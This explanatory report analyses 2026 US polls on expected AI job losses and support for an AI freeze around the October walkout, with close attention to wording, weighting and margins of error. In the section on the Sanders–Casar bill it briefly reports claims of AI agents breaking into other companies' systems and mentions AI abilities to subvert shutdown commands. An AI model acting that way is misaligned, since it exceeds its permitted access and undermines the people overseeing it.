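# US public opinion on AI job losses and an AI moratorium around the October 2026 protests

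## The October 20 protests and how to read the polls reported with them

On October 20, 2026, students and activists across the United States held a National Walkout to Freeze AI. They called for a freeze on the development of more powerful artificial intelligence until public rules were in place. In polls that news outlets reported that month, most Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs and thought it was moving too fast. These results don't show that most Americans supported a freeze, since people who hold those views may still oppose one or want only safety rules. Estimates of support for a freeze in late 2026 depend on how pollsters worded their questions and whom they surveyed.

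### The walkout

Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that launched in August 2026, organized the protests. According to *Freeze AI Now* (2026), a report by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, the group's founders were climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions. Irreplaceable's sign-up page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, at first listed 18 partner groups, and Irreplaceable had 22 a few days before the event. They included the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, the union National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement, and Women's March. A few partners, such as Stop the AI Race and Humans in Control, campaign on AI itself, but most came to the issue from other causes.

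The slogan was "Freeze AI Now". KQED reported that protesters wanted a pause on AI development so that the public and Congress could set guardrails. In Boston, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026), demonstrators also wanted the public to have more say in how companies develop AI and how government regulates it.

This was a harder line than the group had started with. In August, Irreplaceable's home page promised to win "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown". Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* aims for federal legislation in 2029 and binding regulations by January 1, 2030. A freeze lasting until those regulations were in place would run for more than three years, which is probably longer than most people imagine when they hear "pause".

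On the walkout page, the organizers accused AI companies of stealing people's work, destroying jobs, wrecking the climate and surveilling communities. They also quoted AI researchers who think the technology could kill everyone. One of them, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. The organizers cited as a precedent the protest of June 12, 1982, when by their count a million people gathered in Central Park to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons.

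KQED reported rallies across "50 U.S. cities and college campuses", which could mean 50 cities plus the campuses or 50 places in total. A few days before the protests, Irreplaceable's list of sites still awaiting details had 22 entries in 12 states and Washington, DC, and all but three were campuses. The number of places is a poor guide to turnout. KQED saw about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) put turnout in the dozens at SUNY Purchase, a public college north of New York City.

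### The polls in the news that month

News outlets, including France 24, reported the protests alongside opinion polls, one of which found that 71% of Americans expected AI to cause job losses. That figure matches a result from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that 71% of Pew's US participants said AI would lead to fewer jobs.

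A second 71% figure also circulated in October. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) covers five national polls, including one by The Economist and the polling company YouGov in which 71% of registered voters said AI was advancing too quickly. The two figures match by coincidence, because the polls asked different people different questions, so readers can't tell which result "71% of Americans" refers to unless the question is included.

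Other coverage cited different poll questions. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64% of respondents held this view in a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. Two days after the walkout, *2 in 3 Americans Disapprove of How Trump is Handling AI* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that more than six in ten respondents saw a high or very high risk of AI making many jobs useless.

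These figures measure respondents' forecasts about jobs, estimates of risk, ratings of the president and opinions about the speed of AI, but none measures how many people want a freeze. Hendrix's summary comes closest, with between 55% and 77% of respondents saying that AI is moving too fast or should slow down. In two of the five polls he summarizes, though, the reported figure combines people who want AI companies to stop, which would be a freeze, with people who only want them to slow down.

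### Five proposals that share a vocabulary

"Freeze", "pause" and "moratorium" turn up in American AI politics attached to at least five different proposals.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What could carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze, moratorium or pause on advanced AI | Development of more powerful AI, usually until stated conditions are met | Use of the AI that already exists |
| Slowdown | Nothing outright | Development, at a lower speed |
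| Superintelligence ban | AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, permanently | Less capable AI |
| Data-center moratorium | Construction, for a time, of the facilities that run AI | AI research |
| State-law moratorium | The passing or enforcing of AI laws by states | AI development, with fewer rules on it |

Campaigners do not separate these categories as neatly as a table does. Irreplaceable's August "slowdown", for instance, meant preventing AI systems that pose existential risks to humans and the planet, which is much closer to a superintelligence ban than to slower AI development. The group's mission statement on Idealist's *Irreplaceable* page, a listing on a nonprofit jobs site, explicitly mentions superintelligence. Some signs at the San Francisco rally were about data centers and water. A supporter of a data-center moratorium might care about the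 local river and have no view on what OpenAI trains elsewhere.

"Moratorium" has also meant a halt to releasing AI rather than developing it. During the Biden administration, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called for a moratorium on deploying new generative AI, according to Common Dreams. Under that moratorium, companies could have kept training bigger models in private.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to moderate its pace. President Donald Trump rejected the idea. He told reporters, in remarks that Hendrix quotes, that the United States leads China in AI and that he wants to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins". He conceded that the country could put guardrails on the technology. His objection to losing speed applies even more strongly to a halt.

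People searching for polls on an AI moratorium can easily confuse it with the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* quotes Senator Ed Markey's prediction that this "10-year moratorium on state AI regulation" would bring a dark age for the environment and children. The US Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1.

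"Freeze" has also been used to describe opposing policies. In *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption*, Americans for Responsible Innovation announced a campaign against legislation that would "freeze" state and local AI laws. (Preemption means federal law overriding state law.) Public Citizen was a member of that campaign and also a partner in the October walkout, which aimed to freeze AI itself. Its positions were consistent because it wanted more regulation both times.

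Some 2025 polls show Americans against a "moratorium", but the moratorium in question was on state AI regulation, so if anything these polls suggest support for regulating AI. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It* lists two. In May 2025, the polling company Echelon Insights found that nearly three in five likely voters, including half of Republicans, opposed a moratorium on state AI regulation. That November, YouGov asked about blocking state AI rules through a military spending bill, and 57% were opposed and 19% in favor. The same collection includes an October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, in which 64% of adults wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. This result is consistent with the other two, though a reader skimming for the word "moratorium" would think they conflict.

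### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Two of the five proposals are in one bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced on September 3, 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Congress has not passed the bill.

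Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their official summary, define artificial superintelligence in two ways, and a system need meet only one of them:

- It has, or someone could easily modify it to have, capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks.
- It has sufficient capabilities to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

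The bill's first test for superintelligence is lower than the word suggests. Sen. Bernie Sanders, announcing the bill on X, described superintelligence as an artificial mind "smarter than any human" that operates beyond human control. Under the official summary's wording, a system that merely equals people across a broad range of tasks would qualify, even if it remained under human control. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means roughly human-level ability across most intellectual work. If he was right, the ban could reach a product already on sale. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, extends the ban to systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown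 commands, whereas the official summary has a new agency supervise the removal of such abilities.

The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause "advanced AI development", a phrase for which the summary gives no threshold, until a new federal regulator is operating and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause could therefore end without anyone having shown that advanced AI is safe in general, although individual models would then face review. The Future of Life Institute's respondents wanted a pause until AI is proven safe, which could take far longer or never happen. Pollsters have also asked about the bill itself, and those results belong with the other questions that name a pause or a ban.

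The regulator would be a cabinet-level agency with an advisory board of AI experts. It would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their life and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Anyone who tried to evade the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The United States would also pursue international agreements and use tools such as export controls to keep anyone else from building superintelligence.

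The sponsors' argument was about losing control of AI. Sanders's office cited recent cases in which AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other companies' systems. In the announcement, the sponsors did not give job losses, the subject of the 71% figure, as a reason.

### Whom a poll describes

The first thing to check in a poll is the population it describes. "US adults" means everyone aged 18 and over, including people who cannot vote or never have. Registered voters are a smaller group and tend to be older and better educated. "Likely voters" are a still smaller group and less clearly defined, because each pollster decides who qualifies, typically from answers about past voting and plans for the next election. AP-NORC's 64% is a share of adults, while the Economist/YouGov 71% is a share of registered voters.

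Headlines often omit this distinction. Public Citizen, for example, puts the heading "Two Thirds of Americans Want AI Regulation" over a result for registered voters. The gap between the groups may be small on a given question, but it could matter for questions about jobs, since young adults starting their careers are less likely to be registered.

Polls also differ in how they recruit respondents. For a probability panel, a polling organization recruits people at random, often by mailing a sample of postal addresses, so that nearly everyone in the country has a known chance of being invited. AP-NORC and Pew use this method. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers who joined, usually online and for small rewards. YouGov, which conducts the polls for CBS News and The Economist, uses one. Opt-in polls are quick and cheap, and good ones have a respectable record in elections, but volunteers may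 differ from other people in ways the pollster never measures. This is a concern for polls about AI because people who fill in online surveys for small rewards probably spend more time with computers than the average American does.

Pollsters partly correct unrepresentative samples by weighting, which means counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. Suppose young adults are 20% of the population but only 100 of a poll's 1,000 respondents. The pollster gives each of them a weight of 2 and everyone else a weight of about 0.89, so the weighted sample has the right age mix. Polls do this for age, sex, race, education and often past vote all at once. Weighting can correct only for traits the pollster has measured, and it makes the results less precise.

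### The margin of error

The margin of error is the range around a percentage that allows for chance in who ended up in the sample. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result *p*, the usual margin at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is widest when *p* is one half, and pollsters normally quote that widest value, which simplifies to 0.98/√*n*.

CBS News reported a margin of error of ±2.7 percentage points for a poll of 2,064 respondents published in May 2026. Dividing 0.98 by the square root of the sample size (about 45.4) gives a smaller margin of about ±2.2 points.

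Weighting accounts for the difference. When some answers count double, chance variation in who gave them also counts double, so the result varies as much as it would in a smaller unweighted sample. Statisticians call the size of that smaller sample the effective sample size and estimate it by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of the squared weights. In the example with the young adults, 1,000 interviews have an effective sample size of 900. CBS interviewed 2,064 people, but its published margin of 2.7 points implies an effective sample size of about 1,300, from (0.98/0.027)².

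The same arithmetic works on the five polls that Hendrix collected.

| Poll (2026) | Respondents | Margin for a simple random sample | Reported margin | Implied effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov, May | 2,064 | ±2.2 | ±2.7 | about 1,300 |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | 2,051 adults | ±2.2 | ±2.5 | about 1,500 |
| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 adults | ±2.1 | ±2.9 | about 1,100 |
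| Quinnipiac University, September | 1,202 adults | ±2.8 | ±3.5 | about 800 |
| The Economist/YouGov, October | 1,381 registered voters | ±2.6 | ±3.4 | about 800 |
| Fox News, January | 1,005 registered voters | ±3.1 | ±3 | no visible allowance for weighting |

AP-NORC had the most respondents but a wider margin of error than either CBS poll. This doesn't make it a worse poll, because the margin-of-error formula assumes random selection. AP-NORC's panel approximates that, but the YouGov volunteers in the CBS polls do not, so the CBS margins hold only if weighting has corrected for the ways volunteers differ from the public. Fox's ±3 appears to be the formula's unadjusted result, rounded. If so, its true margin is somewhat wider.

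Margins of error are also larger for subgroups. If Republicans were about a third of AP-NORC's sample, the margin for them alone would be around ±5 points. The poll found that 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, but with that margin the true share could be just under half.

The margin of error covers only chance. It doesn't account for an unrepresentative panel or for wording effects, the changes in people's answers that come from how a pollster puts a question or which answers it offers. Quinnipiac's 77% and CBS's 55% come from polls of adults taken within ten days of each other in September, and both totals combine "stop" with "slow down". The gap between them is 22 points, which chance cannot plausibly produce, since the sampling error on that gap is about 4 points (the square root of 3.5² + 2.5²). Readers can look for an explanation in each poll's topline, the document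 in which a pollster publishes its exact questions and overall percentages. Quinnipiac asked whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", while CBS asked about the speed of research and development and attached no such condition.

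## How many Americans expect AI to reduce jobs

In six national polls from 2026, 56% to 79% of respondents said AI would reduce the number of US jobs or was hurting job creation. No more than 21% in any poll thought AI would help. The 71% figure in coverage of the protests is close to what several pollsters found, though its exact source is uncertain.

### Where the 71% figure comes from

The closest match is a survey that Pew ran from June 22 to 28, 2026, four months before the walkout. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reported that 71% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next two decades. The topline, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), has the exact question. Pew asked 3,488 adults to think about the United States "over the next 20 years" and to choose how AI would affect jobs:

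| Answer | August 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs | 64% | 71% |
| More jobs | 5% | 5% |
| Will not make much difference | 14% | 10% |
| Not sure | 16% | 14% |

The margin of error for the 2026 survey was ±1.8 points. Pew showed "more jobs" first to some respondents and "fewer jobs" first to others, so the order didn't favor either answer.

Nothing confirms that France 24 was citing Pew, and at least two other polls are candidates. One is a CBS News poll published on September 18, a month before the walkout. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) described Americans as optimistic about scientific advances but concerned that AI may take jobs. CBS had found 65% expecting fewer jobs in May, so reaching 71% would have required a large but possible rise of six points in four months.

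The other candidate is a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025. AllMind AI's *Americans fear AI permanently displacing workers, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*, a short news summary for investors, reports that 71% of respondents feared permanent job displacement. The poll was 14 months old at the time of the protests, and it measured fear rather than expectation. But reporters often treat fear and expectation as interchangeable, so neither point rules it out.

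The number's meaning depends on its source. If France 24 took it from Pew, it is a forecast about the next 20 years, and leaving out that period makes the forecast sound more immediate than it was. If it came from Reuters/Ipsos, it measures how many people feared something, whether or not they thought it likely.

Pew's question is also about the net number of jobs. Someone who thinks AI will eliminate ten million jobs and create twelve million expects job losses, but would correctly answer "more jobs". The share of Americans who expect some people to lose their jobs to AI is therefore probably higher than 71%. The 71% figure doesn't show how large a loss people expect, because "fewer jobs" covers both a 1% fall and mass unemployment.

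At least two more polls in 2026 found the same percentage on other subjects. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71% said AI development was too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The same pollsters got 71% again among registered voters five months later. AFP's *From graduation boos to voter unease* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 71% opposed AI data centers nearby.

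### Six forecasts from 2026

YouGov was the first of several other pollsters to ask about jobs during the year, in a poll for The Economist on February 13–16. YouGov's *Most Americans say AI will reduce the number of jobs* (2026) reported that 63% expected fewer jobs and 7% expected more. Another 12% expected no effect, according to AI Coachella Valley's *63% of Americans Say AI Will Eliminate Jobs* (2026), a brief on the same poll. Most of the remaining 18% were presumably unsure.

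In March, 70% of the adults surveyed for Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said that advances in AI were likely to decrease "the number of job opportunities for people". In April, Fox News found that 56% thought AI hurts job creation and 21% thought it helps. In May, CBS News (2026) asked whether AI would increase, decrease or have no impact on the number of jobs available in the United States, and 65% chose "decrease".

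The highest figure comes from Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% of respondents said AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, and Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that 6% expected an increase.

| Poll (2026) | Respondents | Period in the question | Fewer jobs | More jobs | Everyone else |
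|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov, February 13–16 | Adults, opt-in panel | None stated | 63% | 7% | 12% no effect, 18% other |
| Quinnipiac University, March 19–23 | 1,397 adults, random phone numbers | None | 70% | 7% | 18% no difference, 5% no answer |
| Fox News, April | Registered voters | Present | 56% (hurts job creation) | 21% (helps) | 23% |
| CBS News/YouGov, May 13–15 | 2,064 adults, opt-in panel | None | 65% | 18% | 17% no effect |
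| Pew Research Center, June 22–28 | 3,488 adults, probability panel | 20 years | 71% | 5% | 10% no difference, 14% not sure |
| Bentley-Gallup, 2026 | Adults | 10 years | 79% | 6% | 15% |

Pessimists outnumber optimists in every row, by nearly three to one in the Fox poll and about fourteen to one in Pew's. The finding that a majority expects AI to harm jobs is about as secure as any in AI polling, but the size of that majority is much less certain.

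### Do 70% and 71% differ?

In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce jobs, compared with 71% in Pew's June poll. Whether that one-point difference is evidence of rising pessimism depends on the polls' margins of error.

The Quinnipiac and Pew results differ by 1 point. Their margins of error are ±3.3 and ±1.8 points, which makes the margin on the difference √(3.3² + 1.8²), or about 3.8 points. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 points in one direction to 5 in the other, so these polls provide no evidence of a rise.

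Published margins of error are calculated for a result of 50%. For results around 70%, the combined margin for the two polls shrinks to about 3.4 points, which doesn't change the conclusion. Even if the same share of the public had held this view in both months, two polls of this size would have differed by at least a point more than half the time.

Rounding makes a one-point gap even less informative. A published 70% can be anything from 69.5% to just under 70.5%, and a published 71% anything from 70.5% to just under 71.5%, so the unrounded results may have been almost identical or almost two points apart.

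The two polls differ on how many people think AI will make little difference to job opportunities. Quinnipiac found 18% and Pew found 10%. Chance can account for about 3 points of that 8-point gap. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and 14% chose it, while only 5% of Quinnipiac's phone respondents gave no answer. Some of the people who told Quinnipiac that AI would make little difference would probably have chosen "not sure" in Pew's poll.

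Sampling error alone doesn't explain the larger gaps in the table. CBS's 65% is 6 points below Pew's 71%, and the combined margin of error for those two polls is about 3.2 points. Gallup's 79% is 8 points above Pew's figure.

### Why the results range from 56% to 79%

Timing explains little of the difference between the polls. In date order, the five polls with known months found 63%, 70%, 56%, 65% and 71%. Public opinion is unlikely to have risen 7 points, fallen 14 and then risen 15 between February and June.

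The results differ partly because the polls asked about different periods. Gallup asked about the next ten years and Pew about the next 20, and they got the two highest results. Quinnipiac and CBS gave no period, and Fox asked how AI affects job creation now. Someone who thinks current AI has eliminated few jobs may still expect later systems to eliminate many, and mentioning a decade or two encourages people to think about those later systems. But a longer period does not always produce more pessimism. Pew's result is 8 points lower than Gallup's, and while AI has more time to eliminate jobs over 20 years, the economy also has more time to create new ones.

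The answer options affected the share of Americans who expect AI to increase jobs far more than the share who expect it to reduce them. YouGov conducted both the February poll for The Economist and the May poll for CBS. In February, 18% of respondents fell outside the three main answers. In May, those three answers added up to 100%, so respondents apparently couldn't say they were unsure. "Decrease" was 2 points higher in May than in February, "no effect" was 5 points higher and "increase" was 11 points higher.

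Opinion may also have shifted in those three months, and CBS named "increase" first in its question, which could have drawn some undecided people to that answer. Still, the simplest explanation is that people with no firm view mostly avoid the pessimistic answer when they have to choose.

In two 2025 polls, most respondents expected AI to reduce jobs. In July, Marist Poll's *AI Use, September 2025* (2025) asked 1,542 adults whether AI will create more jobs than it eliminates or eliminate more than it creates. With no middle option, 67% chose the pessimistic answer, which leaves about a third for the optimistic one. Three months earlier, Quinnipiac had offered a middle option, and 56% expected fewer job opportunities while 13% expected more. Removing the middle option seems to have added about 11 points to the pessimistic share and 20 to the optimistic share. The polls differed in other ways,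 so these numbers are rough, but they are a reason to distrust any claim about how many Americans think AI will create jobs. In 2026 that share was 5% or 18%, depending largely on whether people could say they didn't know.

How pollsters recruit respondents may also affect the results. Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac select respondents at random, and their results range from 70% to 79%. The two YouGov polls used an opt-in panel and found 63% and 65%, which would make sense if online volunteers are unusually comfortable with technology. But Pew and Gallup also named a future period and YouGov did not, so these five polls can't separate the effect of recruitment from that of naming a period. Quinnipiac recruited at random but named no period, and its result fell between YouGov's and those of Pew and Gallup, which fits either explanation.

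Fox's result is 15 points below Pew's 71%. Fox polled registered voters rather than all adults, but that probably explains only a small part of the gap. Registered voters are older on average, and Pew found that people aged 65 and over were about 10 points less likely than younger adults to expect fewer jobs. Raising that group's share of Pew's sample from, say, 22% to 27% would lower Pew's result by only half a point.

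The wording of Fox's question is a better explanation. "Job creation" usually means new hiring, whereas the other pollsters asked about the number of jobs or job opportunities. A voter could think that AI does little to stop companies creating jobs today but will eventually leave fewer of them. Gallup would count that voter as a pessimist, but Fox would not.

### The rise in pessimism

Because wording matters this much, the best evidence of a trend comes from pollsters who repeated their own questions.

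| Pollster | Earlier results | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 64% (August 2024) | 71% |
| Quinnipiac University | 56% (April 2025) | 70% |
| Bentley-Gallup | 75% before 2025, then 73% (2025) | 79% |

All three rose. Quinnipiac's rose the most, by 14 points in eleven months. If its 2025 poll had a similar margin of error to the 2026 one, chance could explain a change of about 5 points at most. Pew's 7-point rise took almost two years and is also too large to be chance, given its sample sizes. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), which reports on the May poll, gives no comparable figure and mentions only that a majority had expected job cuts throughout the previous year.

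Gallup's series, which is longer than the other two, fell slightly in 2025 and then rose 6 points in 2026, to 4 points above its level before the dip. If 2025 was an unusually optimistic year, Quinnipiac's comparison, which starts that year, overstates the long-run change. Gallup also found that three-quarters of Americans already expected AI to reduce jobs before 2026, well before anyone had organized a national walkout.

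The polls differ on who changed their minds. In Quinnipiac's, the share expecting more job opportunities fell from 13% to 7%, and the share expecting little difference fell by the same amount, from 24% to 18%. In Pew's, the share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%, already so low in 2024 that it had little room to fall. The increase in Pew's share expecting fewer jobs came mainly from people who had thought AI wouldn't make much difference, and to a lesser extent from those who had been unsure.

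### Younger adults

The change was largest among young people. McClain and Park break down Pew's results by age:

| Age | Expected fewer jobs, 2024 | Expected fewer jobs, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | +5 |

Adults under 30 make up about a fifth of the adult population, so their 12-point shift accounts for roughly 2.4 points of the 7-point national rise. People aged 30 to 49 shifted less but contributed slightly more because there are more of them. The growth in pessimism about jobs was therefore concentrated among people under 50, not just among students and recent graduates.

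Gallup found a similar shift among young adults over one year rather than two. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of 18-to-29-year-olds who thought AI would reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75%, and the share who thought it would increase them fell from 14% to 5%. Gallup and Pew differ on middle-aged adults, though. The share expecting fewer jobs rose 9 points, to 84%, among people aged 45 to 59 in Gallup's polling, but only 3 points over two years in Pew's overlapping 50-to-64 group.

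Polls also differ on whether young adults are now more pessimistic than everyone else. The age pattern was sharpest in Quinnipiac's March poll, where 81% of Generation Z, defined as people born from 1997 to 2008, expected fewer job opportunities. That compared with 71% of millennials, 67% of Generation X, 66% of baby boomers and 57% of the Silent Generation, born before 1946. In Pew's survey, people under 30 were as pessimistic as other working-age adults. In Gallup's, 75% of people under 30 expected AI to reduce jobs, compared with 79% of adults nationally. CBS reported that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect a reduction.

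Small samples account for part of this difference. If Generation Z made up a fifth of Quinnipiac's sample, the margin of error on its 81% would be around ±6 points, and the true figure could be close to the 73% and 75% that Pew and Gallup found for roughly the same age group.

The pollsters' explanations also conflict. CBS suggested that younger Americans are less pessimistic because they know AI better. Quinnipiac's Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics, said that the people who know AI tools best are "the least optimistic about the labor market".

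Quinnipiac's data give little support to the idea that using AI makes people either more pessimistic or more hopeful about jobs. In the poll, 49% of white-collar workers and 18% of blue-collar workers used AI in their jobs, yet 71% and 73%, respectively, expected fewer job opportunities. If regular use strongly changed people's forecasts in one direction, the shares expecting fewer opportunities should be further apart. How much young adults use AI probably doesn't explain why they are gloomy in one poll and relatively hopeful in another.

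### Party, sex and income

In Quinnipiac's March poll, 78% of Democrats, 73% of independents and 61% of Republicans expected AI to decrease job opportunities. The 17-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is too wide to be explained by sampling error, even with the larger margins of error for each party. Another 24% of Republicans said AI wouldn't make much difference, twice the share of Democrats, and 10% thought it would increase opportunities.

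The partisan split is mild by the standards of American politics. Majorities in both parties expect AI to reduce jobs, though the majorities differ in size. Among Republicans, pessimists outnumber optimists by six to one.

Women (74%) were more likely than men (65%) to expect fewer opportunities. Among income groups, people with household incomes above $200,000 were the least likely to expect this (63%), compared with 76% of those with incomes between $50,000 and $100,000. Views differed little by education, with 73% of college graduates and 68% of other adults expecting a decrease.

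In CBS's May poll, two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately, and they were especially likely to believe that AI would reduce jobs. This may be because people who expect the government to do nothing also expect worse results for workers, or because pessimistic people answer both questions pessimistically.

### Expecting job losses, fearing them and seeing a risk

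Headlines about AI and jobs are based on at least three kinds of poll question. Pew, Gallup and most of the other pollsters in this section asked people to predict AI's effect on jobs. Others asked how concerned people were, or how high they thought the risk was. The percentages often look similar, so readers can easily mistake them for repeated measurements of one opinion.

The Center Square's *Poll* covers a June 2026 survey of 2,585 registered voters under a headline about 70% of Americans being "concerned" that AI will take jobs. That figure is close to Pew's, but these voters' concern was about AI replacing their own jobs, and 34% of them were only "somewhat concerned". People can be somewhat concerned about something they think will probably never happen, such as a house fire.

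People can also rate a risk as high without expecting it to happen. In October, more than six in ten respondents told pollsters that there was a high or very high risk of AI making many jobs useless, International Business Times reported. Many people would call a one-in-three chance of losing their job a high risk. Someone who saw AI job losses that way could rate the risk as high and still answer "not much difference" to a question like Pew's.

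Conversely, some people expect job losses without being very troubled by AI. In its June survey, Pew asked the same 3,488 people about both. While 71% expected fewer jobs, only 52% said that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Even if all the concerned people also expected fewer jobs, another 19% of adults expected fewer jobs but were not more concerned than excited. The real figure must be higher, since some of the concerned people will have been concerned for other reasons.

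Across age groups, too, greater concern about AI did not go with a greater expectation of job losses. Americans aged 65 and over were the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, at 59%, and the least likely to expect fewer jobs. Most of them have retired, so their concern probably has more to do with other things. People aged 50 to 64 were the least likely to be more concerned than excited, at 47%, although 72% of them expected fewer jobs. At least a quarter of that group therefore expected AI to reduce jobs but were not more concerned than excited about it.

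Americans are also more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs nationally than to fear job loss in their own household. In a June poll, 53% feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). In a Pew survey later that month, 71% expected fewer jobs nationally.

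## Worry about one's own job, and what employment data show

Americans are more pessimistic about jobs nationally than about their own prospects. In June 2026, 53% feared that someone in their household could lose a job to AI, but only 30% of employed adults in a March Quinnipiac poll were concerned about their own jobs. Official figures through November show no general loss of jobs to AI, but employers have hired fewer young people in the occupations where AI can do the most.

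### Fear for the household and for one's own job

The 53% comes from a six-day Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults that ended on June 8. Reuters reported that 37% did not worry about this at all and the other 10% were unsure or gave no answer. The margin of error was ±2 points, so the worried group was a narrow majority.

Worry varied little by age, gender or education. The small difference by education is surprising because 50% of college graduates used AI regularly, compared with 34% of people without degrees. Worry varied more by party, with 61% of Democrats worried compared with 47% of Republicans. The poll followed a wave of layoffs that companies had linked to AI, including the software firm Intuit's plan to cut 17% of its staff, and news of them may have increased worry.

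The question covers everyone in the household, so a nurse who feels secure could still say she was worried because her husband writes software. In March, Quinnipiac University asked 800 employed adults only about their own jobs. 10% were very concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, 20% were somewhat concerned, 21% were not so concerned, and 48% were not concerned at all. The share who were very or somewhat concerned rose to 30%, from 21% in April 2025. If the 2025 sample was about as large, chance could explain roughly 5 points of that 9-point rise, so at least some of it is probably real.

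The household wording may explain much of the difference between 30% and 53%. If every worker had a 30% chance of worrying about their own job, regardless of what anyone else at home thought, at least one person would be worried in 51% of two-worker households (1 − 0.7²). This is only a rough comparison, since many households have one worker or none.

In the June survey of registered voters that The Center Square covered, 70% were concerned about AI replacing their own jobs, which is harder to reconcile with the other two results. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in three months, so differences in the questions or samples must explain most of the gap. If 70% is closer to the truth, people are hardly more worried about jobs nationwide than about their own. Quinnipiac's poll is better for that comparison because Quinnipiac asked the same sample both questions.

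| Group | Expected fewer job opportunities | Employed members concerned about their own job | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income under $50,000 | 72% | 30% | 42 |
| $50,000–$100,000 | 76% | 32% | 44 |
| $100,000–$200,000 | 71% | 31% | 40 |
| Over $200,000 | 63% | 21% | 42 |
| White-collar workers | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| Blue-collar workers | 73% | 22% | 51 |
| Generation Z | 81% | 26% | 55 |
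| Millennials | 71% | 34% | 37 |
| Generation X | 67% | 25% | 42 |
| Baby boomers | 66% | 35% | 31 |
| Democrats | 78% | 24% | 54 |
| Republicans | 61% | 26% | 35 |

Concern about one's own job was about the same across household incomes up to $200,000 and about 10 points lower above that. The share who were "very concerned" fell more steadily, from 14% in the lowest income group to 6% in the highest. These subgroups are small, so differences of a few points mean little.

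Women (39%) were much more likely than men (23%) to be concerned about their own jobs, although Reuters/Ipsos found little difference by gender. The household wording could explain that too, since a husband and wife would be thinking about the same jobs.

### Why people rate the country's prospects as worse than their own

Much of the gap could arise because one question was about jobs overall and the other was about the respondent's own job. If everyone correctly believed that AI would eliminate one job in ten, everyone would expect fewer jobs, but most people could still reasonably feel safe in their own. The two questions also went to different groups, because the 37% of Quinnipiac's respondents without a job still gave a forecast. Leaving them out changes little, though, since white-collar and blue-collar workers were about as pessimistic as the whole sample.

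Some people's jobs are more at risk than others. White-collar workers do more of the writing, analysis and coding that AI can do, and they were 10 points more likely than blue-collar workers to worry about their own jobs. But even among white-collar workers, answers about the country and about their own jobs differed by 39 points. Workers in the highest-income households worried least, although 62% of them used AI at work. Differences in exposure help explain who worries, but not why every group is more pessimistic about the country than about itself.

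Generation Z had the widest gap in the table, at 55 points. Its members may be judging their situation accurately. Research suggests that young workers are harmed mainly by not being hired, and Quinnipiac asked only people who already had jobs whether those jobs might become obsolete.

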